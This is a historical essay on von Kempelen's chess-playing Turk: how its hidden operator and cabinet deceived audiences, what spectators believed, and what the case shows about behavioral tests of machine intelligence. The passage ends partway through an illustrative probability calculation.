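# Why audiences believed in the chess-playing Turk, and what it shows about behavioral tests of machine mind

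## What was the Turk, and what is a behavioral test?

The Turk was a life-size wooden figure in Turkish dress that sat behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top and seemed to play chess by machinery. Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official of the Hungarian royal chamber with a gift for mechanics, built it and first showed it at court in Vienna in 1770. Kempelen and a second owner, Johann Maelzel, exhibited it as an automaton, a machine that performs a lifelike action by its own mechanism once started.

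A human chess player sat hidden in the Turk's cabinet at every exhibition and chose its moves. This report calls the hidden player the operator (nineteenth-century writers usually say "director") and the person who presented the show, first Kempelen and later Maelzel, the exhibitor. Some spectators guessed that there was an operator and others did not. Because we know the answer, it is easy to judge their reasoning unfairly.

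### The figure and its career

An Oxford graduate who withheld his name saw the Turk in London and described it in *Observations on the Automaton Chess Player* (1819). The cabinet was three and a half feet long, two feet deep and two and a half feet high (about 107 by 61 by 76 centimetres), and it stood on casters so the exhibitor could roll it around the room. A wooden seat joined the figure to the back of the cabinet. The figure looked down at the board, with its right arm along the top of the cabinet and its left arm raised as if to hold a long pipe. The board was fixed in place, and Ernest Wittenberg's article *Échec!* (*American Heritage*, 1960) gives its size as eighteen inches square. Before a game the exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors to show wheels and brasswork, then closed them, took away the pipe and wound the machine with a key. The figure made its moves with its left arm.

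In 1769 Kempelen watched a Frenchman named Pelletier perform magnetic experiments for the Empress Maria Theresa and told her that he could build something more surprising. He had the Turk ready about six months later. After the first Vienna shows he rarely showed it until the court had him bring it out again for a visiting Russian grand duke. In 1783 and 1784 he toured with it through Paris, London and the German cities. In Paris, François-André Philidor, the leading player of the time, beat it, and Benjamin Franklin played it. Kempelen died in 1804, and in 1805 his son sold the Turk to Maelzel, a musician and builder of mechanical instruments now associated with the metronome. Napoleon played it at Schönbrunn Palace in 1809. His stepson, Eugène de Beauharnais, then bought it for thirty thousand francs, and Maelzel got it back on credit some years later. Maelzel showed it in London from late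 1818 to about 1820. He arrived with it in New York in February 1826 and opened there on 13 April. He toured the United States for most of the next decade and died at sea in 1838. A Philadelphia physician, John Kearsley Mitchell, acquired the Turk in 1840 and gave it to a museum, where a fire destroyed it on 5 July 1854. Three years later *The Chess Monthly* printed a full explanation of how it had worked.

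The physician's son, Silas Weir Mitchell, wrote that explanation in *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player* (1857), recording what his father had learned by reassembling the dismantled Turk. Two years later Fiske, in *The Book of the First American Chess Congress* (1859), printed a long history of the Turk by George Allen, a professor of Greek in Philadelphia who had tracked down people who had known Maelzel. Allen thought that the elder Mitchell, dictating nearly twenty years after the event, had mixed up things Maelzel told him with things he had read. He rejected Mitchell's story that Napoleon wrapped the figure in a lady's shawl to blind it. He also doubted that Frederick the Great ever bought the Turk, since Kempelen still owned it when he died. Later accounts still repeat such legends. Evans (1939), in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton*, and Wittenberg both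 describe games against Frederick and against George III of England for which there is no good evidence.

Mitchell deserves more trust on the mechanism because his father had climbed into the cabinet and worked the arm. Allen corrected him on the order in which the exhibitor opened the doors and on how Kempelen's first operators hid, but referred readers to Mitchell's article for the machine's construction. Mitchell also reports that a careful examination found no evidence that the Turk ever worked without someone inside. The names of several operators from Maelzel's years survive, but nobody knows who sat in the cabinet for Kempelen.

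### How the operator saw and made moves

The operator sat on a low seat that slid along rails, which let him stay out of sight while the exhibitor opened the doors. Once the doors were shut, he could neither see nor reach the chessboard above his head.

Magnets let the hidden operator follow the opponent's moves without seeing the board. According to Mitchell, Kempelen had hollowed out each of the sixty-four squares from below, leaving only a thin layer of wood. Under each square hung a small balanced lever with an iron disc on it, and a number from 1 to 64 marked the square. The opponent's chessmen contained magnets, so a man standing on a square pulled the disc below up against the wood and held it there. When the opponent lifted the man, the disc dropped and swung for some seconds, long enough for the operator to notice which one it was. When the opponent put the man on another square,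 the disc under that square rose and stuck to the wood.

The operator had a second, smaller chessboard in front of him, with the same numbers and with holes in the squares. Its pieces had pegs that fit the holes, so he could not knock them over in the cramped space. He worked by candlelight. Each time the opponent moved, the operator repeated the move on this board so that it matched the one above him, and then thought about his reply.

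If the opponent's bishop on square 30 captured the Turk's pawn on square 12, for example, the disc under 30 fell and began to swing. The disc under 12 had been hanging idle, since on Mitchell's account the Turk's own men held no magnets, and now it jumped up. The operator moved the pegged bishop from 30 to 12 on his own board and took off the pawn. The discs showed him only that a magnet had left one square and arrived at another, not which piece had moved, so he had to know the starting position and keep his own board up to date. In a full game he already knew the starting position. When Maelzel offered only the last stage of a game, Mitchell says, the operator had a little book of the positions, and Maelzel had a matching copy to show the opponent.

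Because the Turk's own pieces had no magnets, the operator could not tell whether they had moved correctly. If the wooden fingers fumbled a pawn, no disc would move.

The operator moved pieces on the upper board with a pantograph, a frame of jointed rods that makes one point copy the movements of another (draughtsmen use them to resize drawings). One end ran up through the figure's body and formed part of its left arm. The other end was a steel point in the operator's hand. He made his move on the small board first, then set some noisy wheels running and lifted the point, which raised the Turk's arm. When he put the point into the hole on a square of his own board, the Turk's hand came to rest over the same square above. Twisting the rod opened or closed the fingers. He picked up the piece, carried it to the new square, let it go, and brought the arm back to its cushion. Separate strings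 moved the head and the eyes.

The wheels and brass plates that spectators saw through the open doors had no part in this. Mitchell says they were very thin and served only to deceive. The sound of clockwork during a move came from machinery whose only purpose was to make that sound.

In Kempelen's time the opponent sat at the Turk's own board. Under Maelzel the opponent usually sat at a separate table, behind a silk cord, and Maelzel walked between the two boards, repeating each side's moves on the other's board. So Maelzel, not the opponent, moved the pieces whose magnets the operator was watching.

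### Judging a thing by what it does

A behavioral test judges a system only by what it does, without examining how it does it. In a driving test, for example, the examiner watches how the candidate handles the car and does not need to know how the candidate's brain works. A chess match is also a behavioral test. The most famous example in arguments about machine minds is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text conversation alone. People rely on such tests partly because they often cannot inspect a system's inner workings, and partly because for many purposes they care only about its behavior.

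An opponent who lost to the Turk had carried out a sound but limited behavioral test. He could conclude that whatever was choosing the moves had played better than he had, and this remains true even though a hidden operator chose them. The further conclusion, that the wheels in the cabinet were choosing the moves, was false. Spectators had based it on an inspection of the insides, when the exhibitor opened the doors, and Kempelen had designed the insides to mislead them.

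Three different questions come up here, and both the Turk's spectators and people who argue about machines today tend to run them together:

- What produces the behavior?
- How far does the ability extend?
- Does producing the behavior amount to thinking?

What produces the behavior may be a machine, a person or some combination. The Turk's chess came from its operator, with the help of the levers that carried out his choices and the exhibitor who relayed the moves. Mitchell also found the remains of a small brass dial, numbered from 0 to 9 and set into the back of the cabinet, which the exhibitor and the operator could use to signal to each other. He supposed that Kempelen or Maelzel had used it to advise a weak operator in a difficult position. Allen, in Fiske's book, thought that it belonged to a different act, in which Kempelen had the figure answer spectators' questions by pointing to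 letters of the alphabet. If Mitchell was right, two people may have chosen some of the moves together.

Capability means what a system can do across tasks and conditions, as distinct from one performance. Even someone who had been told about the operator would not have known the Turk's capability. Maelzel's first season in New York, as Allen describes it in Fiske, shows why. Maelzel had arrived without a strong player, so he trained the wife of the man who worked his rope-dancing puppets. She was no match for the city's amateurs over a whole game, so Maelzel offered only endgames, positions with few men left on the board. He chose ones that the side moving first could win even with what looked like the worse position, and he reserved the first move for the Turk. At the opening exhibition, the opponent chose the side with an extra pawn and lost in five moves. They swapped sides, the Turk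 moved first again, and the opponent lost again in about as many moves.

The Turk had won the same position from both sides, which a beginner could do by learning the winning lines, but to the audience it must have looked like mastery. That autumn William Schlumberger, who had made his living teaching chess at a Paris café, reached Boston and took over inside the cabinet, and Maelzel began to offer full games. The Turk could now do much more, though the figure, the board and the levers were the same as in New York. A spectator who had seen only a five-move win could not have told which operator he was watching.

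The Turk's operator was thinking, on any ordinary understanding of the word, and the wooden figure was not. Whether producing the behavior amounted to thinking is easy to answer here only because a person chose the moves. If the wheels had really chosen them, knowing that would not have settled the question. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, few people seriously doubted that a machine had produced the moves, and the result showed how well it played. People could still disagree about whether it had been thinking.

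Evans shows the problem with merging the questions. In 1939 he argued that chess requires knowledge and reflection, that no machine could ever supply these, and that a human must therefore be behind any chess-playing figure. He used a view about what thinking requires to decide what was inside the box. He happened to be right about the Turk, but the same reasoning would imply that a person was inside Deep Blue.

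## Did spectators really believe that the machine could think?

Some spectators believed that the wheels in the cabinet were playing chess. Hardly any of those who left a record claimed that the wheels were thinking, and nobody knows how common either opinion was. Witnesses who tried to explain the Turk said that the mechanism chose the moves by itself, that the exhibitor chose them and passed them on by a wire or a magnet, that a person inside the cabinet chose them, or that a spirit did.

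People could also mix these answers. *Observations on the Automaton Chess Player*, by an Oxford graduate, separated the "moving force", which raised the arm and closed the fingers, from the "directing force", which decided where the arm should go. A visitor could easily think that clockwork moved the arm and a person made the decisions. When an early writer reports that people took the Turk for a machine, he may mean only that they thought clockwork moved its arm.

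### The mechanism

Louis Dutens, a clergyman and traveller, played the Turk and described it in a letter of 1771, which Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Androides* (1778) gives in English. He wrote that he had examined the figure and the table closely and was sure there was no boy in them. He noticed that Kempelen moved the table from time to time to remove any suspicion of a secret connection. When Dutens cheated by moving his queen like a knight, the Turk put the queen back. He called the figure his "mechanic opponent" and thought it quicker and more skilful than many people he had played, but he did not try to explain how machinery could choose a move.

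The encyclopaedia's compilers reasoned that chess takes more judgment than many more important tasks, so trying to build a wooden chess player ought to seem as ridiculous as trying to build a wooden preacher. They would scarcely have believed Dutens without a second witness, but they found one in a letter sent from Paris in May 1777 to Sir William Forbes of Edinburgh. Its writer had visited the Turk with several English gentlemen, one of whom played it. The party left the game unfinished because everyone there was "fully satisfied that this wooden Turk did play the game". The writer, who did not understand chess, added that no one dared to guess "on what principle, or who directed", so even these visitors, who were as sure as any on record, allowed that someone might be directing the machine.

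After Kempelen showed the Turk in Britain, Encyclopaedia Britannica no longer had to rely on letters. A later version of its entry *Androides* said that the public had now had "ocular demonstration" of the machine. But the London public had only seen a figure making moves, which did not show them where the moves came from.

A different contributor retracted the claim in Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Automaton*, a short correction to the 1797 edition, and admitted that the encyclopaedia had given the story "full credit". Years earlier, in Scotland, he had seen two showmen exhibit a figure that wrote words. He noticed that it never wrote while both men were in view, insisted on seeing them together, and threatened to expose them to the whole town. One of them then confessed that his partner worked the figure from behind a screen. After that, the contributor suspected a trick in every automaton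 that seemed to change its motions to suit the circumstances.

The contributor quotes a passage from the encyclopaedia entry he was correcting, according to which the Turk could not play unless Kempelen or a substitute stood near "to direct its moves". He still counted this as belief in mechanical chess, even though the entry described a machine with a human director.

### The exhibitor

The Oxford graduate concluded by elimination that the exhibitor chose the moves. He ruled out a hidden person because the exhibitor was willing to show the interior before and after a game. He ruled out a helper in the next room because Kempelen had shown the Turk in the imperial palace, where nobody could have prepared the walls. He ruled out magnetism because Kempelen had let people put the strongest magnets they liked against the figure. That left the exhibitor, guiding the arm by a wire or a piece of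 catgut hardly thicker than a hair.

The graduate thought that the exhibitor was responsible for the chess, but that clockwork raised the arm, bent the joints and gripped the piece once the exhibitor had touched a spring. He also thought that the clockwork, with no human help beyond winding, performed the knight's tour, in which a single knight visits every square of the board once.

New Yorkers had similar theories in 1826. Allen reports in Fiske that one man was sure Maelzel signalled the reply by the way he set down the opponent's piece. Another sent Maelzel an anonymous letter claiming to have seen him touch springs on the sides of the cabinet, and Maelzel was amused enough to keep it. Allen thought Maelzel welcomed such guesses because he could refute them in public. On some evenings he stayed twenty feet from the Turk except when he had to make the opponent's move on its board.

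### A person in the cabinet, or a spirit

Karl Gottlieb von Windisch, a friend of Kempelen, published a set of letters about the Turk in 1783, and an English translation appeared by 1784. *The Chess Automaton*, a mocking history by the English chess writer George Walker, includes long extracts. Windisch first thought that the cabinet held a child of ten or twelve, and he says that many other visitors were saying so aloud. After Kempelen opened the doors and lifted the figure's clothes, Windisch searched the corners, decided that nothing even the size of his hat could be hidden there, and gave up the idea with some embarrassment. He did not conclude that the wheels played chess. He wrote that winding the machine could only keep it moving and had nothing to do with its ability to respond to the game, which he admitted he could not explain.

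Windisch also gives the only report of a spectator who believed a spirit was involved. An old lady, he writes, crossed herself, sighed and went to hide by a distant window, because she was sure that a demon was in the figure. Windisch was a friend of the inventor and told the story for comic effect. It may be true, but one anecdote cannot show that fear of spirits was common.

Other writers still maintained that a person was hidden inside. Philip Thicknesse, an English author who went to see the Turk to expose it, argued in a 1784 book that it contained a child and that the clockwork was there to mislead. In a popular French book of conjuring tricks from the same year, Henri Decremps had a character modelled on Kempelen say that a similar automaton was operated by a dwarf who was a famous chess player.

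Baron Joseph Friedrich zu Racknitz came much closer to the truth in Dresden in 1789. He built his own copy of the Turk, with magnetised chessmen, little iron balls on silk threads, a second board inside and a pantograph. Allen found the copy so similar to Kempelen's design that he wondered whether one of Kempelen's operators had revealed the secret.

Hardly anyone who read English learned of this accurately. Thomas Collinson, an Englishman, heard about the discovery at Dresden and wrote about it to his friend Charles Hutton, a well-known mathematician who had believed that a machine could play chess. In Collinson's version, a thin, well-taught boy sat almost directly under the board. Collinson also gave Racknitz, the discoverer, the name Joseph Frederick "Freyherre", mistaking *Freiherr*, German for baron, for a surname. Hutton accepted the correction and printed Collinson's letter in an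 addendum to his mathematical dictionary. More than twenty years later, the New York *Evening Post* advertised Maelzel's opening with the claim that the Turk's secret had puzzled even Dr Hutton.

In London, Willis (1821) argued in *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player* that a full-grown player could hide in the cabinet, and he published drawings of the player's positions. Allen thought that Willis had guessed the hiding place fairly well, but Willis wrongly believed that the player looked out through the figure's waistcoat and put his own arm inside the Turk's. A Boston pamphlet on the Turk's history and workings, probably by Gamaliel Bradford, came out in 1826 before Maelzel opened there, so some Bostonians had read an analysis of the show before they bought a ticket.

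The New Yorkers who worried Maelzel most watched his household rather than the cabinet. They noticed that a certain Frenchwoman was always visible except during the first hour of the show, when the Turk played. Maelzel told the secret to William Coleman, the editor of the *Evening Post*. Coleman's son then took a turn operating the Turk while the Frenchwoman sat outside and played against it. The *Evening Post* was among the papers that reported most fully on the Turk, but its later enthusiasm is poor evidence of what New Yorkers believed, because its editor knew how the trick worked.

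The same kind of clue turned up ten years later with a different operator. In June 1836, the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player* summarised a new essay by Edgar Allan Poe and mentioned that Maelzel's attendant Schlumberger, who had no obvious duties, was always missing during the game.

### What Kempelen said about it

Kempelen claimed much less for the Turk than his admirers did. According to Walker, he told friends that it was "a trifle, not without merit as to its mechanism", and that its effects seemed wonderful because the idea was bold and he had been lucky in his choice of means for carrying out "the illusion". By 1819 the Oxford graduate had heard something similar, that the invention's chief merit was how well it deceived the spectators.

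Walker thought that the description of the Turk as a trifle should have convinced any sensible person that it was a hoax, since a machine that really played chess would be far from a trifle. The inference is fair, but it doesn't establish what kind of hoax the Turk was. The Oxford graduate took the hint to mean that the exhibitor guided the arm by some simple means, and he went on admiring the machinery.

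Kempelen was also less candid during a performance than with his friends. Windisch reports that he kept a small casket on a table near the Turk, looked into it during play, and assured visitors that the Turk could not play without it. Most people assumed that the casket was there to draw attention. When Kempelen found that somebody suspected a boy was hidden inside the Turk's cabinet, he opened it to prove them wrong. He admitted in general terms that the Turk was an illusion, but he tried to disprove the correct explanation, that a person was hidden inside.

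Windisch seems to have been comfortable calling the Turk an illusion. "Is it an illusion? So be it," he wrote, adding that it was one that did honour to the human mind. He may also have been expressing Kempelen's views. Clockwork Game's *Bibliography*, a reading list on the Turk, notes that some people think Kempelen strongly influenced his letters and perhaps made their illustrations.

Paying visitors, like the inventor's own circle, could enjoy the Turk as an illusion. Willis, who was sure that a man was inside, ended his exposure by praising the "pleasing delusion" that the Turk produced in its audience. New York newspapers printed explanations of the secret and refutations of them, and the *Evening Post* joked that people had guessed it at least a dozen times in the first week. Only about a hundred people came on the opening night, but soon Maelzel was turning away a hundred a day for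 lack of room. The guesses did not hurt business, and the argument in the papers probably helped it.

A game in Baltimore in 1827 suggests that most spectators cared more about the Turk's show of indignation than about who won. Joshua Cohen, a young physician and regular visitor, took the weaker-looking side of an endgame to oblige Maelzel, and after an hour he was about to give checkmate. Maelzel asked him to make an illegal move instead, to show off one of the Turk's powers. The Turk shook its head, thumped the cabinet and put the piece back, and the audience applauded. A few keen chess players called out to ask what had happened to the game, but nobody took any notice.

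Some spectators may still have sincerely believed that the machine could think. We can't tell how many from ticket sales, because people who thought the machinery was playing and people who wanted to expose Maelzel's trick both paid to see it. We can't tell from his secrecy either, because he had to protect the secret even if audiences saw the Turk only as a puzzle, which would lose its value once everyone knew the answer.

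### The Baltimore discovery of 1827

Two Baltimore youths nearly exposed Maelzel's secret in the last week of May 1827. They had failed to work out the trick by watching the show, so they climbed onto the roof of a shed overlooking the space behind the curtain. After the show, Maelzel rolled the Turk back there. The day was very hot, and he opened the shutters and lifted the top off the cabinet to let Schlumberger out. The boys saw a tall man in shirtsleeves climb out and recognised him.

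One of the boys told his father, and the story spread. On Friday 1 June the *Baltimore Gazette* printed it under the heading "The Chess-player Discovered". Maelzel dismissed it as another pretended discovery and said no one would frighten him into paying hush money. Friends who knew the boys' families warned him to take it seriously. He considered repeating his New York trick, with a local friend named Willig operating the Turk while Schlumberger played against it in full view.

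According to Allen, he did not need to, because "nobody credited the pretended discovery". The *National Intelligencer* of Washington, then the most respected newspaper in the country, suggested that Maelzel had planted the story himself to keep up interest in his show. Other editors followed its lead and dropped the story. Allen's explanation was that the public, having seen the secret defeat mathematicians and monarchs for half a century, wanted it to be too deep for two boys to find.

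Allen's word "nobody" is too strong, because his own evidence shows that the *Gazette* believed the boys, as did the friends who warned Maelzel. Maelzel closed for the summer at once. When he reopened in October, he showed the public a mechanical panorama of the burning of Moscow and offered the Turk only to private parties on request. Allen was also writing thirty-two years later, from what people in Baltimore remembered.

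The *Intelligencer*'s editor could also doubt the exposure without believing in the machine. An editor who thought that a showman had planted a false exposure already saw him as someone who deceived the public for money. That editor might well have suspected a hidden player and found only this particular story too convenient.

More people seem to have listened when an insider revealed the secret. Jacques Mouret, a strong French player who had operated the Turk for Maelzel, explained it to a Paris magazine in 1834. A leading French chess journal repeated his account in more detail in 1836, and American newspapers copied the journal. Allen thought this version nearly convinced people and was the real reason Maelzel became reluctant to feature the Turk in his last years.

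### How many believed?

Modern summaries contradict each other. Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path* says most people thought that Maelzel's chess player was a fake controlled by a human. The 18th-Century Common's *"The Mechanical Turk" and Automata of the 18th Century* says most spectators were happily convinced that it was an impressive piece of machinery. They may differ partly because the first is about America in the 1820s and 1830s and the second is mainly about the eighteenth century. Neither gives a count. The 18th-Century Common also says the fire that destroyed the Turk was in New York, when it was in Philadelphia, so its generalisations need some caution.

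The nearest thing to an estimate from the time of how many people believed the machine could think is Willis's 1821 remark about "the prevailing opinion, which attributes these movements to machinery". Willis was referring to the belief that machinery moved the arm, which is not the same as believing that the machinery chose the moves. He distinguished automata that run on machinery alone, automata whose machinery a person secretly directs, and fakes in which a hidden person does everything. Somebody who thought that Maelzel steered the clockwork with a thread would therefore have shared the prevailing opinion.

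Walker borrowed the classification and used it more explicitly. He wrote that for seventy years the crowd had put the Turk among the automata that machinery moves with secret human help. If he was right, most people were wrong about how a human was involved, but never thought that machinery could reason. Walker despised the crowd and offered no evidence of what it believed, so this is only a contemporary's impression. Still, it is consistent with Dutens's worry about hidden connections, the words "who directed" in the 1777 letter, and the New Yorkers' watching Maelzel's hands.

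Some people did go further. In 1836 Poe wrote, in the essay that *E. A. Poe and the Turk* reprints, that some people of good understanding called the Turk "a pure machine, unconnected with human agency in its movements". Poe was about to argue against them, so he had a reason to make them sound numerous and respectable. Willis had the same reason. Much of the evidence for this belief in Maelzel's time comes from people who did not share it.

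The people who published solutions are not a fair sample of the audience either. They were probably more curious and more skeptical than the average visitor.

One modern suggestion is that people judged the Turk according to their view of human beings. Religious and humanist writers, who thought that no machine could reason, looked for a hidden player, while those who were ready to see people and animals as machines believed that the mechanism itself was playing. Willis fits this pattern, since he held that chess was the "province of intellect alone" and looked for a person inside. The encyclopaedia's compilers do not, because they also thought that chess required reason, yet they accepted the machine on the word of witnesses. The contributor who corrected them became a skeptic because he had caught two showmen cheating.

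Nobody asked the Turk's audiences what they believed, and most people who paid to see it wrote nothing about it. Maelzel used to say that the Germans wondered and kept quiet, the French shouted their admiration, and the English argued over whether a machine could play without a man inside. He said the first American to approach him offered to build him another for five hundred dollars. This is a showman's joke, but it probably describes a mixed audience better than either modern summary does. Allen wrote that New Yorkers in 1826 "half believed" that a man who had invented so much could also have invented a machine that calculated at chess.

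## How did opening the cabinet convince people that nobody was inside?

Before a game, the exhibitor opened the Turk's cabinet, held a candle inside and turned the cabinet around to show the audience the back. Spectators could check that each part had nobody in it at the moment they looked. Many concluded that nobody was inside the cabinet at all, but this didn't follow, because the operator could move from one part to another while they were looking elsewhere.

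### Inside the cabinet

The cabinet had two compartments side by side above a long drawer. The Oxford graduate's *Observations on the Automaton Chess Player* describes the smaller compartment, on the spectators' left, as full of little wheels, levers and cylinders. The larger one held only a few wheels, some small barrels with springs and two metal quarter-circles.

The machinery that seemed to fill the small compartment took up only the front part, leaving room behind it for a man's head and body. The drawer went back only about a foot and a half, according to Mitchell's explanation, which Evans reprints, though it seemed to run the full depth of the cabinet. Its rear panel ran on wheels, and the drawer's sides caught the panel and drew it forward as the exhibitor pulled the drawer out, so the drawer looked deeper than the space it had come from. Behind the drawer was an empty trough as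 long as the cabinet, which Willis put at one foot two inches wide and eight inches high (about 36 by 20 centimetres).

The operator's seat slid in this trough on greased runners that fitted iron rails nearly three feet long. He sat with his legs stretched out behind the drawer and could slide from one compartment to the other without getting up. Two thin doors, each half as thick as the wall between the compartments, hid the gap. As he slid, he pulled one door after him and pushed the other in front, so anyone looking into either compartment saw what seemed to be a solid partition. In the larger compartment he had to bend his knees, which lifted a loose section of the floor. When he slid back, the section dropped flat again.

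### The order of the doors

Mitchell's account has the exhibitor open all the front doors at once, while the operator is already behind the machinery, and shut them before turning the cabinet round. George Allen compared it with what Windisch, Racknitz and Willis had written and concluded that Mitchell had the order wrong. Both Kempelen and Maelzel, he thought, used the same routine. With some details from Willis, it went like this:

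1. The exhibitor unlocked the small front door. Spectators saw machinery that seemed to fill the compartment. The operator was sitting in the larger compartment, behind its closed doors.
2. The exhibitor went to the back, opened a little door behind the same compartment and held a lighted candle there. Spectators saw the light glimmer through the wheels and could tell that nothing large was in the way. They were right, since the operator was still next door.
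3. The exhibitor took the candle away and locked the little back door. The small front door stayed open, but spectators could no longer see past the machinery, so the operator could now move.
4. The exhibitor came back to the front without hurrying, drew out the drawer and unpacked the chessmen, a box of counters and a cushion. Meanwhile the operator slid across and settled behind the machinery, in the compartment that the audience had just inspected.
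5. The exhibitor opened the two large front doors and the back door of the larger compartment and held up the candle again. Spectators saw an almost empty space. The operator's legs were under its floor and the rest of him was behind the partition.
6. The exhibitor shut the back door of the larger compartment and wheeled the cabinet round with the front doors swinging loose. He lifted the figure's clothes and opened two more doors, in its trunk and its thigh. The operator was just inside the locked back door of the smaller compartment.
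7. The exhibitor turned the cabinet to face the audience, locked the front and spent some time at the back, apparently adjusting the works. Inside, the operator swung the partitions and false machinery against the walls to make a single space. He took down the green cloth that covered the underside of the chessboard and signalled at the back window that he was ready.

The fourth step was the important one. Spectators had seen that nobody was in the small compartment, and its front door was still open, so they assumed that nobody could get into it without their noticing. Willis saw that this assumption let the exhibitor safely leave the door open. The exhibitor locked the little back door because the operator's head would soon be close to it. He left his keys hanging in the other back door, so anyone who noticed the locking would probably think he had done it only because he needed the keys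 for the other door.

Allen thought the show would have been seriously weakened if the exhibitor had shut everything before turning the cabinet, as in Mitchell's version, because a skeptic could have asked about it. Maelzel instead wheeled the cabinet round with its front doors flapping, which Allen called "sublime effrontery".

The hiding place also worked at close range. Allen tells how, after Maelzel's death, Dr Mitchell invited the pupils of a Philadelphia girls' school to see the restored Turk. He left out the silk cord that had kept Maelzel's audiences back and let the girls crowd round and touch the cabinet while he opened one door after another. None of them found the operator, young Lloyd Smith, who sat behind the machinery and watched them through narrow gaps with his eyeglass. Allen was a friend of Smith's and may have embellished the story, but it is plausible, because however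 closely the girls looked, Mitchell still decided which doors were open together.

Anyone who made the exhibitor open the little back door while the large front doors stood open would have exposed the trick. The contributor who corrected the Encyclopaedia Britannica had caught the two Scottish showmen in a similar way, by insisting on seeing both men at once.

### What Willis noticed

Willis worked out much of this from his seat, and his argument relies mostly on things that anyone in the room could have noticed.

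Willis pointed out that the exhibitor always opened the doors in the same order. If Maelzel had only wanted to show stationary machinery, the order wouldn't have mattered, and he would sometimes have varied it by accident. Willis thought this alone was enough to arouse suspicion. I think it is weaker evidence than that, because performers repeat themselves from habit, and Maelzel was giving three shows a day in London. But the fixed order does fit a hidden operator better than a real machine, whose owner could have opened any combination of doors that a visitor asked for.

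Willis also noticed that Maelzel showed the machinery only at rest, and shut and locked the doors before it was supposed to start working. An inventor whose machine really moved the arm, Willis argued, would surely want people to see at least some of it running, if only to prove that he wasn't cheating. Willis expected the reply that an inventor with a secret to protect would hide a running machine because its motion shows how the parts work together. He asked why Maelzel would then show the same parts so freely when they were still, and he doubted that a glance at one moving part could give away the secret. An honest inventor could still have been overcautious, but it would have been odd for him to show so much of the mechanism and never a wheel in motion.

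Willis's best point was about how much the audience had seen, because it doesn't depend on guessing what an honest inventor would do. He wrote that most spectators left believing that the exhibitor had shown them every part of the cabinet, and that all of it was open to inspection by the end. He estimated that "nearly half of the chest" was out of sight at that stage. The audience never saw the trough behind the drawer, and all they saw of the back of the small compartment was candlelight through wheels.

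Two careful witnesses made the mistake that Willis described. Windisch told his readers not to imagine, "like many others", that Kempelen shut one door as he opened another, and said that visitors saw the entire automaton uncovered at the same time, with all its doors open. But Willis found that the engraving of Kempelen's drawing in Windisch's own book showed both back doors closed when the cabinet was turned round. The Oxford graduate also wrote as if Maelzel had opened the front doors, the back doors and the drawer together and then moved the Turk round "in this state", though he may just have been shortening his description. Either account would have led readers to think that the whole interior was visible at once.

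Willis wrongly believed that the operator put his own arm inside the Turk's. He thought the Turk's elbow had to be drawn back awkwardly to make room for a man's arm, and that the pipe was there to account for the pose. Evans says that anyone who accepts Mitchell's explanation has to give up this theory. But the mistake doesn't damage the rest of Willis's argument. To show that the opened cabinet could still contain a full-grown player, he needed only one arrangement that would work, whether or not Kempelen had used it.

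### Magnets, distance and noise

The Oxford graduate was right that Kempelen's test with visitors' magnets ruled out a magnet steering the arm, but it did not rule out magnets in the chessmen. A visitor's magnet might have lifted a disc or two under the board, but a hidden player who knew the position could presumably have ignored those discs. The test seems to have discouraged people from looking for other ways the machine might use magnets.

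Willis and the graduate both saw Maelzel's London shows but drew different conclusions from his movements. The graduate noticed that Maelzel usually walked up and down but came over to the cabinet, especially its right side, when the Turk was about to move, and inferred that he was touching a spring. Willis noticed that Maelzel was often much too far away to touch anything. If the figure could move "a single joint" at such times, he wrote, something else must be working it. Both observations were accurate, but only Willis's could settle the question, because one move made while Maelzel was out of reach refutes the theory that he controlled every move from close by.

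Robert Gilmor, a Baltimore merchant, had the same difficulty on 8 May 1827. According to Evans, who quotes his diary, Gilmor decided that Maelzel played the game by pressing concealed keys under the ledge of the cabinet, though he admitted he couldn't connect some of the moves with anything Maelzel did. He could not conceive that a man was in the desk. He thought that would be "a contemptible trick", and that the owner of automata as beautifully made as the trumpeter and the rope-dancers would not stoop to one. His impression of Maelzel's character, as well as the open doors, led him to dismiss the right answer, though he later changed his mind.

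Gilmor also saw how useful it was that Maelzel could always claim the machine needed attention. The elderly Charles Carroll, the last surviving signer of the Declaration of Independence, was playing the Turk, and Maelzel wanted him to win. When the Turk was about to checkmate Carroll, Maelzel stopped the game, took a light and went to fix the interior. Play resumed, and Carroll won. Gilmor supposed that Maelzel had used the pause to speak to his assistant.

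The winding key and the noise of wheels encouraged people to believe that clockwork moved the figure. People knew that a clock runs after someone winds it, and the figure began to move just after the exhibitor turned a key. Willis remarked that anyone could imitate these sounds, and that the turns of the key did not correspond to the work the machine was supposed to be doing. The noise also covered the sounds of the operator rearranging the inside of the cabinet. Allen tells of one evening when a sound between a rattle, a cough and a sneeze came from inside the Turk as Maelzel was bringing it out from behind the curtain. Maelzel, plainly alarmed, pushed it back, then brought it out again and carried on as if nothing had happened.

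### How the Oxford graduate reasoned

In *Observations on the Automaton Chess Player*, the graduate called a hidden person the "most obvious" explanation and considered how such a person might follow the game, perhaps through a transparent chessboard. He rejected this explanation because he thought the open doors and the candle made the inside of the cabinet and figure almost transparent and lit its "most secret corner".

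The graduate argued by elimination, which works if the list of explanations is complete and each rejection is sound. His list included the true explanation, but he rejected it because he saw nobody inside and no room for anybody, which didn't prove that nobody was there. Showing the inside again after the game added little evidence, since an exhibitor who could hide a man once could do it again the same way.

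He held his own theory, that the exhibitor guided the arm by a fine wire or thread, to a much lower standard. He had not seen one, but said that it could do the work without anybody noticing, and he did not allow that a hidden man might also go unnoticed. The distinction had some merit, since a man is much bigger than a thread. But the cabinet was three and a half feet long, and it belonged to a showman whose predecessor had hinted that the merit of the invention lay in deceiving people.

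### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a spectator walks in thinking there is a 60% chance that a person is hidden inside, a 30% chance that the exhibitor secretly controls the figure, and a 10% chance that a machine is playing. I made up these numbers to show how the reasoning works.

The exhibitor opens the cabinet and it looks empty. To revise his opinion, the spectator has to ask how likely this was under each explanation. If the exhibitor or a machine is choosing the moves, nobody is inside and the cabinet is certain to look empty. If a person is inside, the chance that it looks empty depends on how well the exhibitor can hide people. Suppose the spectator thinks hiding a person is almost impossible and puts that chance at 2%.

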